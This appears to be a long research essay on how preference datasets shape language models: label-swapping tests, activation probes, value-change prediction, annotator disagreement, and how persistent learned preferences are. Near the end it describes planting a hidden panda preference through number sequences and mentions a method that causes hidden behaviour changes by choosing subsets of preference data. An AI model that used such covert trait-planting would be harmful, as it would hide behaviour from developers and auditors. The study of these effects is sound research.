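Retraining on edited data can show which pairs caused a change, which an R² across features can't. Movva and colleagues swapped the labels on the 1,000 LMArena pairs in which refusal was most marked, and a reward model's accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Accuracy rose as they swapped more labels. The original accuracy was far below the 25% expected from guessing, so the reward model had learned to favour unsafe answers, which is consistent with the −31-point effect of refusing.

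Because only the labels changed, the result is good evidence that those pairs strongly influence the reward model's choices on safety questions. It also supports the direction of the measured preference and shows that the SAE feature can find pairs worth correcting.

The result is weaker evidence of how much weight the reward model gives to refusal itself. In the swapped pairs, one response correctly refuses a toxic request and the other often contains unsafe content. The responses differ in harmfulness and probably in tone and detail, so swapping the label reverses the preference on all of these at once. The 1,000 pairs are also extreme examples. The feature is active on 16% of LMArena pairs, and swapping the labels on typical pairs among these might have much less effect.

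The experiment also does not show which strength score is best, because with a single feature, Δ, p × Δ and the regression coefficient all predict the same direction of change. A researcher could compare the scores by swapping the same number of labels for each of several features and checking which score best predicts how much the reward model's preference for each feature changes. The experiment used a reward model, so it does not show how much a language model trained with that reward model would change.

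Goodfire's work on probes starts from a behaviour and looks for the pairs responsible. It uses OLMo 2 7B, which refused certain harmful requests before DPO but complied afterwards if the user added an instruction such as a word limit. The method has three steps:

1. For 150 such requests, run the answers from before and after DPO through the starting model, subtract the first answer's average activations from the second's, and average the differences. The result is a direction that represents the change in behaviour.
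2. For each training pair, subtract the rejected response's average activations from the chosen response's.
3. Rank the pairs by how closely their directions match the direction of the behaviour.

Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs produced the 63% reduction mentioned earlier. Swapping their labels instead produced the 78% reduction, but slightly lowered performance in mathematics. Removing every pair that involved the four worst of the 20 models that generated the data reduced the harmful behaviour by 84%. At 30,000 pairs, the probe did better than a language model's toxicity ratings and a method based on training gradients, but both alternatives did better than the probe with the fewest pairs removed. The comparison also somewhat favours the probe, because the probe started from examples of the exact behaviour, whereas the language model rated toxicity in general.

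This method explains a change after it has happened, since the first step needs answers from the trained model. It also can't show why the data as a whole taught one behaviour and not its opposite. In the top-ranked pairs, which have similarities to the harmful direction of up to 0.59, the chosen response complies. In the bottom-ranked pairs, where similarities go down to −0.63, the chosen response refuses. A researcher who read only one end of the list could conclude that the dataset teaches compliance or refusal, depending on the end, so predicting the outcome requires combining the evidence from both.

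### Predicting how values change

The MATS researchers who studied Olmo 3 tried to predict what training would change by averaging over the whole dataset. Their evaluation has 43,960 questions, each with a choice between two values, such as luxury and restraint. A language model judges how strongly an answer supports each value. A Bradley–Terry model then turns these comparisons into scores for 265 values, so the researchers can rank the values before and after training.

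To predict the changes from preference data, they subtracted the rejected response's activations from the chosen response's, as the probe method does. They measured how far each difference pointed in the direction of each value and averaged the results over the dataset. This average resembles a frequency-weighted effect, because many weak differences can contribute as much as a few strong ones. They also tried text embeddings and training gradients, and applied similar methods to supervised fine-tuning.

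The researchers compared the predicted and actual rankings of change with a Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings match exactly and about 0 if they are unrelated. Most correlations were positive, so the predictions were better than chance. Activations worked better for DPO, and text embeddings worked better for supervised fine-tuning. But they describe their results as "somewhat inconclusive" and suspect that their approximations were too simple.

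A developer can use the method to predict that one value will gain more than another, but not how large either change will be. A value's direction in the activations may include something that almost any dataset would push towards, so a positive average doesn't mean that the model will express the value more.

Much of the apparent success may come from predicting a single change, in how often the model refuses. Some values in the evaluation, such as respect for intellectual property, often lead to refusals, while others rarely do. If training makes a model refuse less, the scores for values that favour refusal tend to fall together. The rankings for many leading models also follow this pattern. Claude models scored higher on values linked to refusal, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 scored lower.

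Getting 265 values roughly in order is therefore much weaker evidence than 265 separate correct predictions. If every value depended only on refusal, guessing at random whether refusals would rise or fall would produce a perfect ranking half the time and a reversed one otherwise. The number of training runs is a better measure of the amount of evidence.

The researchers checked this by writing a second evaluation with questions and model answers that avoided refusals. Value changes were still correlated with the original refusal measure, but less strongly, which suggests that the values also share a broader factor related to safety. On some runs, the predictions fitted better than the refusal measure did, so they contained some information that the refusal measure didn't. They also indicated whether refusals would rise or fall, which the refusal measure alone can't do.

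Predictions from 1% of a dataset were similar to those from all of it. This suggests that the values were spread widely through the data, unlike the physics sycophancy, which a random 1% sample could easily miss. Training only on the half of a dataset that agreed with its overall direction made the changes larger, while training only on the other half made them smaller and harder to predict. The average therefore helps predict the changes, but something else affects how strongly a model responds to it.

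### Why the starting model matters

One of the method's clearest failures was on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. The method predicted that DPO would make the model safer, because the chosen responses were safer than the rejected ones, but the model became less safe. The researchers explain that the chosen responses were still much less safe than what the model would have written itself.

The labels rank a mildly harmful answer above a very harmful one. If the model would have refused, no pair compares either answer with that refusal. Training can then make the mildly harmful answer more likely and the refusal less likely. Measures based only on chosen and rejected responses, including the win-rate effect and the frequency-weighted effect, can't detect this problem because they don't use the model's own answers.

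Scores based only on the data also mispredicted the effect of reversing the labels. The researchers trained the same starting model on 16,000 of Olmo 3's DPO pairs, once with the original labels and once with every label reversed. Reversing the labels changes the sign of each feature's frequency-weighted effect but not its size, so these scores predict equal and opposite changes. But the reversed labels produced larger and more predictable changes, mostly towards values linked to refusal. The researchers conclude that it was easier to make this model safer than to undo its existing safety training.

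This asymmetry can't come from the first training step. DPO starts with a score gap of zero for every pair, so reversing all the labels exactly reverses that step. It must arise later in training, or because equal but opposite changes to the model's weights affect its answers by different amounts.

One reason to expect unequal effects is that, in the formula Bhalla and colleagues use for an ideally trained model, the reward multiplies a response's starting probability. Suppose the reward for a feature multiplies the odds of using it by 10, and nothing else about the responses matters. The table shows the effect for different starting rates, calculated from the formula rather than measured in experiments.

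| Rate before training | Rate after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | +0.1 |
| 1% | 9.2% | +8.2 |
| 10% | 52.6% | +42.6 |
| 50% | 90.9% | +40.9 |
| 99% | 99.9% | +0.9 |

The learned preference is equally strong in every row, but the visible change ranges from almost nothing to more than 40 points. This helps explain why the planted traits needed supervised fine-tuning first. It also means that a strong preference in the data may barely affect a model that already shows the preferred behavior nearly all the time.

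A starting model's activations and answers can both help predict what training changes. The activations show how the model represents the training text, and the answers show how it behaves before training. The MATS researchers found that fine-tuning on buggy code lowered some safety-related values. Activations predicted these changes moderately well, but text embeddings, which represented the data as ordinary coding questions, did not. WIMHF uses text embeddings from a separate model, so a high R² for SAE features taken from the starting model is not direct evidence that WIMHF's scores would predict training equally well.

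Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, include the starting model in a measure of how useful a preference pair is for training:

DCRM = (σ(reward margin) − 0.5) / (edit distance + log-probability difference + 1)

The reward margin is how much higher a reward model scores the preferred response. The edit distance is the number of token changes needed to turn one response into the other, and the log-probability difference is the gap between the log-probabilities the starting model assigns to them. A pair scores high if the preferred response is clearly better but otherwise similar to the other response.

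Across training runs with three small models, a dataset's average DCRM correlated at 0.59 with improvement on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat quality. That accounts for about a third of the variation, and none of DCRM's three components correlated as strongly alone. DCRM can help a developer choose between datasets, but it doesn't predict which behaviours will change.

The same experiments show how much the starting model can matter. Training on Huang and Goyal's pairs of answers from Gemma 2 raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's win rate on AlpacaEval by 3.3 points. Training the smaller Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the same pairs with the same labels raised its win rate by 10.4 points. Every feature's effect and prevalence were identical in the two runs. DCRM was only about 10% higher for the second model, so even DCRM accounted for little of the difference.

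A developer can check for the HH-RLHF problem before training by having the starting model answer a few hundred of the dataset's prompts. Suppose 40% of chosen responses refuse, compared with 20% of rejected ones. The frequency-weighted effect is then 20 points in favour of refusing. If the starting model refuses 80% of the same prompts, the developer shouldn't assume DPO will increase refusals, even though the labels favour them.

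## What effect and frequency leave out

Checking the starting model's answers can improve a prediction about training, but it adds no information about the annotators. Win rates and prevalence count choices without measuring how much each choice mattered to the person who made it, and they average over people who wanted opposite things.

### How much annotators cared

Suppose that in 20% of pairs only one response ends with a summary, and annotators always choose that response, though they care little about the summary. In another 2% of pairs, only one response recommends a dangerous dose of a drug, and annotators always reject it. Both win-rate effects are 100 points in size, so the frequency-weighted effects are 20 points for the summary and 2 for the dose. If avoiding the dangerous dose mattered 50 times as much to people as getting a summary, weighting by importance would reverse the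 order (20 for the summary, 100 for the dose), but a researcher could not infer the factor of 50 from the labels.

Win rates contain some indirect evidence of how strongly people hold a preference, because people tend to choose less consistently when they hardly care. But someone can be perfectly consistent about a trivial matter, and consistency is hard to measure because most large datasets include each comparison only once.

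Kaufmann and colleagues look for other evidence of intensity, such as how long an annotator took to decide. People often decide faster when they have a strong preference, but they also read at different speeds. The researchers' method, ResponseRank, therefore compares times only within groups of similar comparisons, called strata. A stratum might contain one annotator's judgements of responses of similar length.

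ResponseRank sorts the comparisons in a stratum from fastest to slowest. It then trains the reward model so that the score gaps between chosen and rejected responses follow the same order. An extra item with a fixed score of zero always comes last, which pushes every gap above zero. For two comparisons with gaps s₁ (the faster choice) and s₂ (the slower one), the model gives this ranking the probability

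P = e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + 1) × e^s₂ / (e^s₂ + 1)

If s₁ is 1.7 and s₂ is 0.5, P is 0.42. Swapping the two gaps lowers P to 0.17, so training to raise P teaches the model to assign larger gaps to faster choices. The method uses only the order of the response times, which limits the distortion when an annotator takes a break. The second fraction equals σ(s₂), so a stratum with a single comparison gives ordinary Bradley–Terry training.

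In simulations where the researchers knew the true size of every preference, ResponseRank matched ordinary training while using only 61–83% as much data. With real annotators, the results depended on which signal of preference strength it used. The researchers trained reward models on MultiPref, a dataset in which four crowdworkers judged each comparison, and tested them on RewardBench 2. Ranking comparisons by how far the four agreed raised the score by 3.0 points over ordinary training. Ranking them by whether annotators had called their preference "slight" or "clear" raised it by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Ranking them by response time did poorly, possibly because annotators also had to rate and justify their choices, which made the times harder to interpret.

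Agreement between annotators, the best of these signals, is closer to a win rate for a single pair than to a measure of intensity. Four people can all prefer a response that is only trivially better, or split evenly over a difference they all care about. The 3-point gain therefore mainly shows the value of collecting several labels per comparison. Stated strength comes closer to measuring intensity, and there is some evidence that these ratings are meaningful. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated "much better" choices more consistently than "slightly better" ones. Where a dataset records such ratings, a researcher can calculate a feature's effect separately for slight and clear preferences.

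*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) changes the training method instead of the labels. DPO predicts that the preferred response wins with probability σ(βΔr), where Δr is the gap between the two responses' log-probability ratios. A larger β makes the predicted probability change more sharply with the gap, and DPO uses the same β for every pair. MixDPO treats β as varying from choice to choice, learns its distribution during training, and averages σ(βΔr) over that distribution. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the trained model's answers to those of the model before preference training, for two shapes of the β distribution.

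| Dataset and model | DPO | MixDPO, log-normal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia-2.8B | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM, Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Community Alignment, Pythia-2.8B | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| Community Alignment, Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| HH-RLHF, Pythia-2.8B | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-3.2-1B | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

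The paper's headline gain of 11.2 points comes from the gamma version on PRISM, but that version lost 11 and 17 points on HH-RLHF. The log-normal version did at least as well as DPO in all six tests, though the gain was statistically clear in only one. DPO's β stayed at 0.1 while MixDPO could change its average β, so some of the improvement may come from a better average rather than from letting β vary.

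Imai and colleagues interpret the learned spread of β as a measure of how much preference strength varies in a dataset. The spread shrank quickly on HH-RLHF and more slowly on PRISM and Community Alignment. But random label noise can produce the same pattern. Suppose β is 0 for half of the choices and 2 for the rest, so the first half are decided at random. The predicted win rate is then 0.25 + 0.5σ(2Δr). The formula is the same if β is 2 for every choice and a random quarter of the labels are flipped by mistake.

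MixDPO doesn't remove the early advantage of frequent features either, although the paper criticises DPO for letting common, weak preferences outweigh rare, strong ones. Its first training step is still proportional to the frequency-weighted effect, as in ordinary DPO. The method also requires β to be positive, so it can represent differences in how strongly people prefer a response but not in which response they prefer.

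### When people want opposite things

If half the annotators favour a feature by 40 points and the other half disfavour it equally, its win-rate effect is zero. Random mistakes also pull effects towards zero, but a researcher can distinguish them from disagreement if the same people label many pairs.

Movva and colleagues did this with Community Alignment by fitting a separate regression for each annotator on each feature, which gives each person their own slope. They then estimated the average slope and the standard deviation of slopes across annotators, τ, after allowing for the noise in each person's estimate. The last column below is calculated from those two numbers, assuming that slopes follow a bell curve.

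| Feature | Average slope | τ | Share with the opposite preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative prose, not lists | −0.37 | 0.42 | 19% |
| Prose without an outline or letter template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
| Sustainability and eco-friendly options | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| Direct, practical suggestions | +0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
| No mention of food or cooking | +0.02 | 0.07 | 39% |

Prose has the most negative average slope in the dataset and by far the largest τ. The paper estimates that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs to lists, close to the 19% calculated from the rounded figures. This estimate comes from a bell curve rather than a count of people, so it could be wrong if annotators actually fell into two separate camps.

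We can show how large these differences are by converting the slopes into approximate win-rate effects, using the feature's 16% prevalence. The effect is about −76 points for an annotator one standard deviation below the average, about +6 for one standard deviation above, and about +53 for two above. The published figure of −48 points does not describe most of these annotators well.

The food row shows that the share of dissenters doesn't measure how strongly they hold their preferences. Nearly two in five annotators may have the opposite preference from the majority, but the slopes are so close to zero that this preference affects hardly anyone's choices. For prose, a smaller minority has preferences strong enough to affect its choices.

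A developer who knows about this disagreement can let the model adapt to the user. When Movva and colleagues personalised their predictions for prose alone, the AUC on held-out choices rose by up to 1.1%, a small gain partly because only 16% of pairs differ on this feature. They suggest personalising formatting but not political content, where giving people what they already prefer could create an echo chamber.

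Averages also depend on who did the most labelling. Someone who labels 300 pairs has 30 times the influence of someone who labels 10. Imai and colleagues found that models trained with DPO on PRISM and Community Alignment tended to be worse at fitting the choices of education groups with few comparisons. Averaging within each group and then across groups makes such differences easier to see, but the estimate for a small group will be noisy.

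### When a preference changes sign

Preferences can also conflict between datasets. For example, flippant jokes help a response on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it on HH-RLHF. Movva and colleagues found that Reddit users favour a critical stance that emphasises harms, while Community Alignment annotators disfavour it. LMArena voters strongly prefer an informal tone, but in PRISM it has the largest effect of the features compared, and that effect is negative.

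Pooling datasets hides these conflicts. The pooled frequency-weighted effect is the average of the separate ones, weighted by each dataset's share of the pairs. Dividing it by the pooled prevalence gives the pooled win-rate effect, before any adjustment for length. Suppose jokes have an effect of +20 points in dataset A, where 20% of pairs differ on them, and −20 points in dataset B, where 5% do. If the two datasets have the same number of pairs, the pooled win-rate effect is +12 points.

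| Share of pairs from A | Pooled p | Pooled Δ | Pooled p × Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | +20 | +4.0 |
| 50% | 12.5% | +12 | +1.5 |
| 20% | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| 0% | 5% | −20 | −1.0 |

With equal numbers of pairs from each dataset, the pooled data show a 12-point preference for jokes, because A has four times as many pairs that reveal a preference about jokes. When A makes up a fifth of the mixture, the pooled preference disappears. People's tastes are the same in every row, so a developer could reverse the sign of the score just by adding more of one dataset.

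A model trained on the mixture may not learn this average. If the prompts show which dataset a conversation resembles, the model can learn both preferences, as with headings in different subjects. If the prompts look alike, the labels conflict and the model is likely to learn the preference with the larger pull. Movva and colleagues warn about mixing such data but did not train models on mixtures to test the risk.

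It also isn't clear whether such conflicts come from the people or the setting. Reddit users were upvoting comments in public threads, while HH-RLHF crowdworkers were judging a chatbot they had often tried to provoke. The same person might enjoy a joke in the first setting and dislike it in the second. Asking one group of annotators to label pairs from both datasets would help separate the two explanations. Until then, it is safer to report a feature's effect for each dataset than one pooled number.

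### How hard a preference is to remove

Developers often train a model further after it has acquired a preference, sometimes to remove that preference. It would be useful to know from the original data how much training removing it will take.

A preference learned from more data may not last longer. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes fine-tuning models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of a desired behaviour, such as safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more examples of the desired behaviour scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster under the opposing examples before levelling off. Part of the faster fall may be due to the higher starting scores, which left more room to drop.

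Ji and colleagues compare the model to springs in series, where larger datasets correspond to stiffer springs. In this analogy, fine-tuning disturbs what the model learned from a small alignment dataset much more than what it learned in pretraining, which would explain why models tend to return to their earlier behaviour. But the analogy alone also suggests that alignment training should be harder to undo when its dataset is larger, so it doesn't obviously explain the faster fall. The effect was stronger in larger models, but the largest model tested had only about 7 billion parameters. The experiments also used example answers rather than preference pairs.

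*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether the data predict persistence. It uses survey questions that most Democrats answered differently from most Republicans. In each training set, a fixed share of examples had the Democrats' answer and the rest had the Republicans'. Every example has one of the two answers, so this share is like a win rate, not a prevalence. A set with 70% Democratic answers is comparable to one with a 40-point win-rate effect.

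The researchers first made eleven versions of Llama-3.1-8B by supervised fine-tuning, with Democratic shares from 0% to 100%. They then trained each version again on different mixtures and looked for the one that made the model agree equally with both parties. The answer depended heavily on the method:

- With more supervised fine-tuning, a mixture between 40% and 60% was enough for all eleven versions.
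- With DPO, a balanced mixture left each version close to where it started. Versions with extreme preferences needed a clear majority of opposing answers.
- With group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers and reinforces those with above-average rewards, no mixture restored the balance for some versions. If nearly every sampled answer is the same, their rewards hardly differ and the model has little to learn from.

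The formulas explain the contrast between supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce the frequencies in its examples, so balanced examples push it towards 50%. DPO measures changes from the starting model, and balanced labels give no reason to change. If a model starts with odds of 99 to 1 and DPO continues until its predictions fit the labels, returning to even odds requires a share w of opposing labels, where

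ln(w / (1 − w)) = β × ln 99

w is 61% when β is 0.1 and 91% when β is 0.5. These figures are calculated and don't come from the experiment, but they show that how hard a preference is to remove depends on the later training's settings as well as the original data.

In this experiment, the win-rate effect in the first dataset partly predicts how much opposing data DPO needs, but it is a poor predictor of the amount needed for further supervised fine-tuning. The removal tests did not vary prevalence, so they can't show whether a rare preference is easier to remove than a common one.

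Liu and colleagues also compared models that had learned similar preferences in different ways. They measured how often an intervention flipped an answer from the favoured party's to the other party's. The table covers models that favoured Democratic answers after two stages of training.

| Preference after the first stage | Instruction to give the opposing answer | Scaling back the last training update | Fine-tuning on opposing answers |
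|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 14% | 1% | 26% |
| Neutral | 39% | 13% | 29% |
| Republican | 2% | 59% | 37% |

Models that had switched from Republican to Democratic answers almost never changed their answers in response to an instruction, but they were the easiest to change through their weights. The 59% figure is partly a result of the method, because scaling back the last update undoes the training that had reversed their preference. Still, fine-tuning on opposing answers also flipped more of their answers. These are averages for one model and one topic, and each row combines models with agreement scores anywhere above 0.6, so the final preferences may not have been equally strong. The results do suggest that any claim that a preference is hard to remove needs to specify the method of removal.

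Whether a preference persists also depends on the content of later training. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) argues that the examples most likely to undo alignment are those furthest from what the aligned model would predict. Later training also affected how well a model remembered facts in *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), which taught a model one fact and then ten others. The model kept 8–9% of the original facts when the later facts were taught by repeating the same statement, and 44–48% when they were taught with varied examples. How the original fact had been taught made little difference. If preferences behave like facts, which they may not, no measurement on the original dataset could predict persistence well. The starting model also matters, since reversing Olmo 3's labels changed that model more than the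 original labels did.

### Measuring a preference in a model's answers

The alternative is to measure strength in the trained model's behaviour and check whether it survives the changes the developer plans to make, such as quantization, which stores the model's weights with fewer bits to save memory.

Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, tested this on a preference they had planted in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They instructed one copy of the model to prefer pandas and had it continue sequences of numbers, then fine-tuned other copies on 7,500 of the continuations. The word "panda" never appears in this training data, yet the fine-tuned models named the panda as their favourite animal much more often, an effect called subliminal learning. Measured with a list of readable features, a preference for pandas would have a prevalence of zero in this data, so no score based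 on such a list could detect it. The paper also cites a method that produces hidden changes in behaviour by selecting subsets of existing preference data, so the problem isn't confined to number sequences.

To measure the preference, Masud and Shefa asked for a favourite animal in 50 different ways and averaged the probability of the answer "panda". They subtracted the same average for control models, which they trained on number sequences from a copy without the panda instruction. Dividing the result by the difference at the standard 16 bits gives the relative strength in the last column.

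| Version | Planted preference | Controls | Relative strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 53–56% | 17% | 1 |
| 8-bit (HQQ) | 57% | 17% | 1.0–1.1 |
| 4-bit (HQQ) | 61–67% | 17% | 1.2–1.3 |
| 4-bit (NF4) | 28–30% | 18% | 0.3 |

At 4 bits, two common quantization methods, HQQ and NF4, had rounding errors of almost equal size, but one made the preference stronger and the other removed most of it. When the researchers shuffled HQQ's errors among neighbouring weights, the relative strength ranged from 0.2 to 1.6. Measuring the weights would not have revealed this, because both methods preserved over 99% of the change that fine-tuning had made.

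Models that learned the preference from text about pandas were much more stable, starting at about 51% and staying between 50% and 53% in the same three quantized versions. Two preferences can look equally strong in a model's answers but respond very differently to the same change. It isn't clear that subliminal learning explains the difference, because the models trained on panda text needed only 9 training steps, compared with 342 for the others, and their weights changed less. The experiment also covers only one model, one harmless preference and two training runs of each kind.

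The control models are the most useful part of this design for preference data. A developer could train one model on the original pairs and another on the same pairs, balanced so that a feature wins as often as it loses, then compare how often the two models show the feature. Repeating the comparison after further fine-tuning, and at the final product's numerical precision, would show how much of the preference remains.
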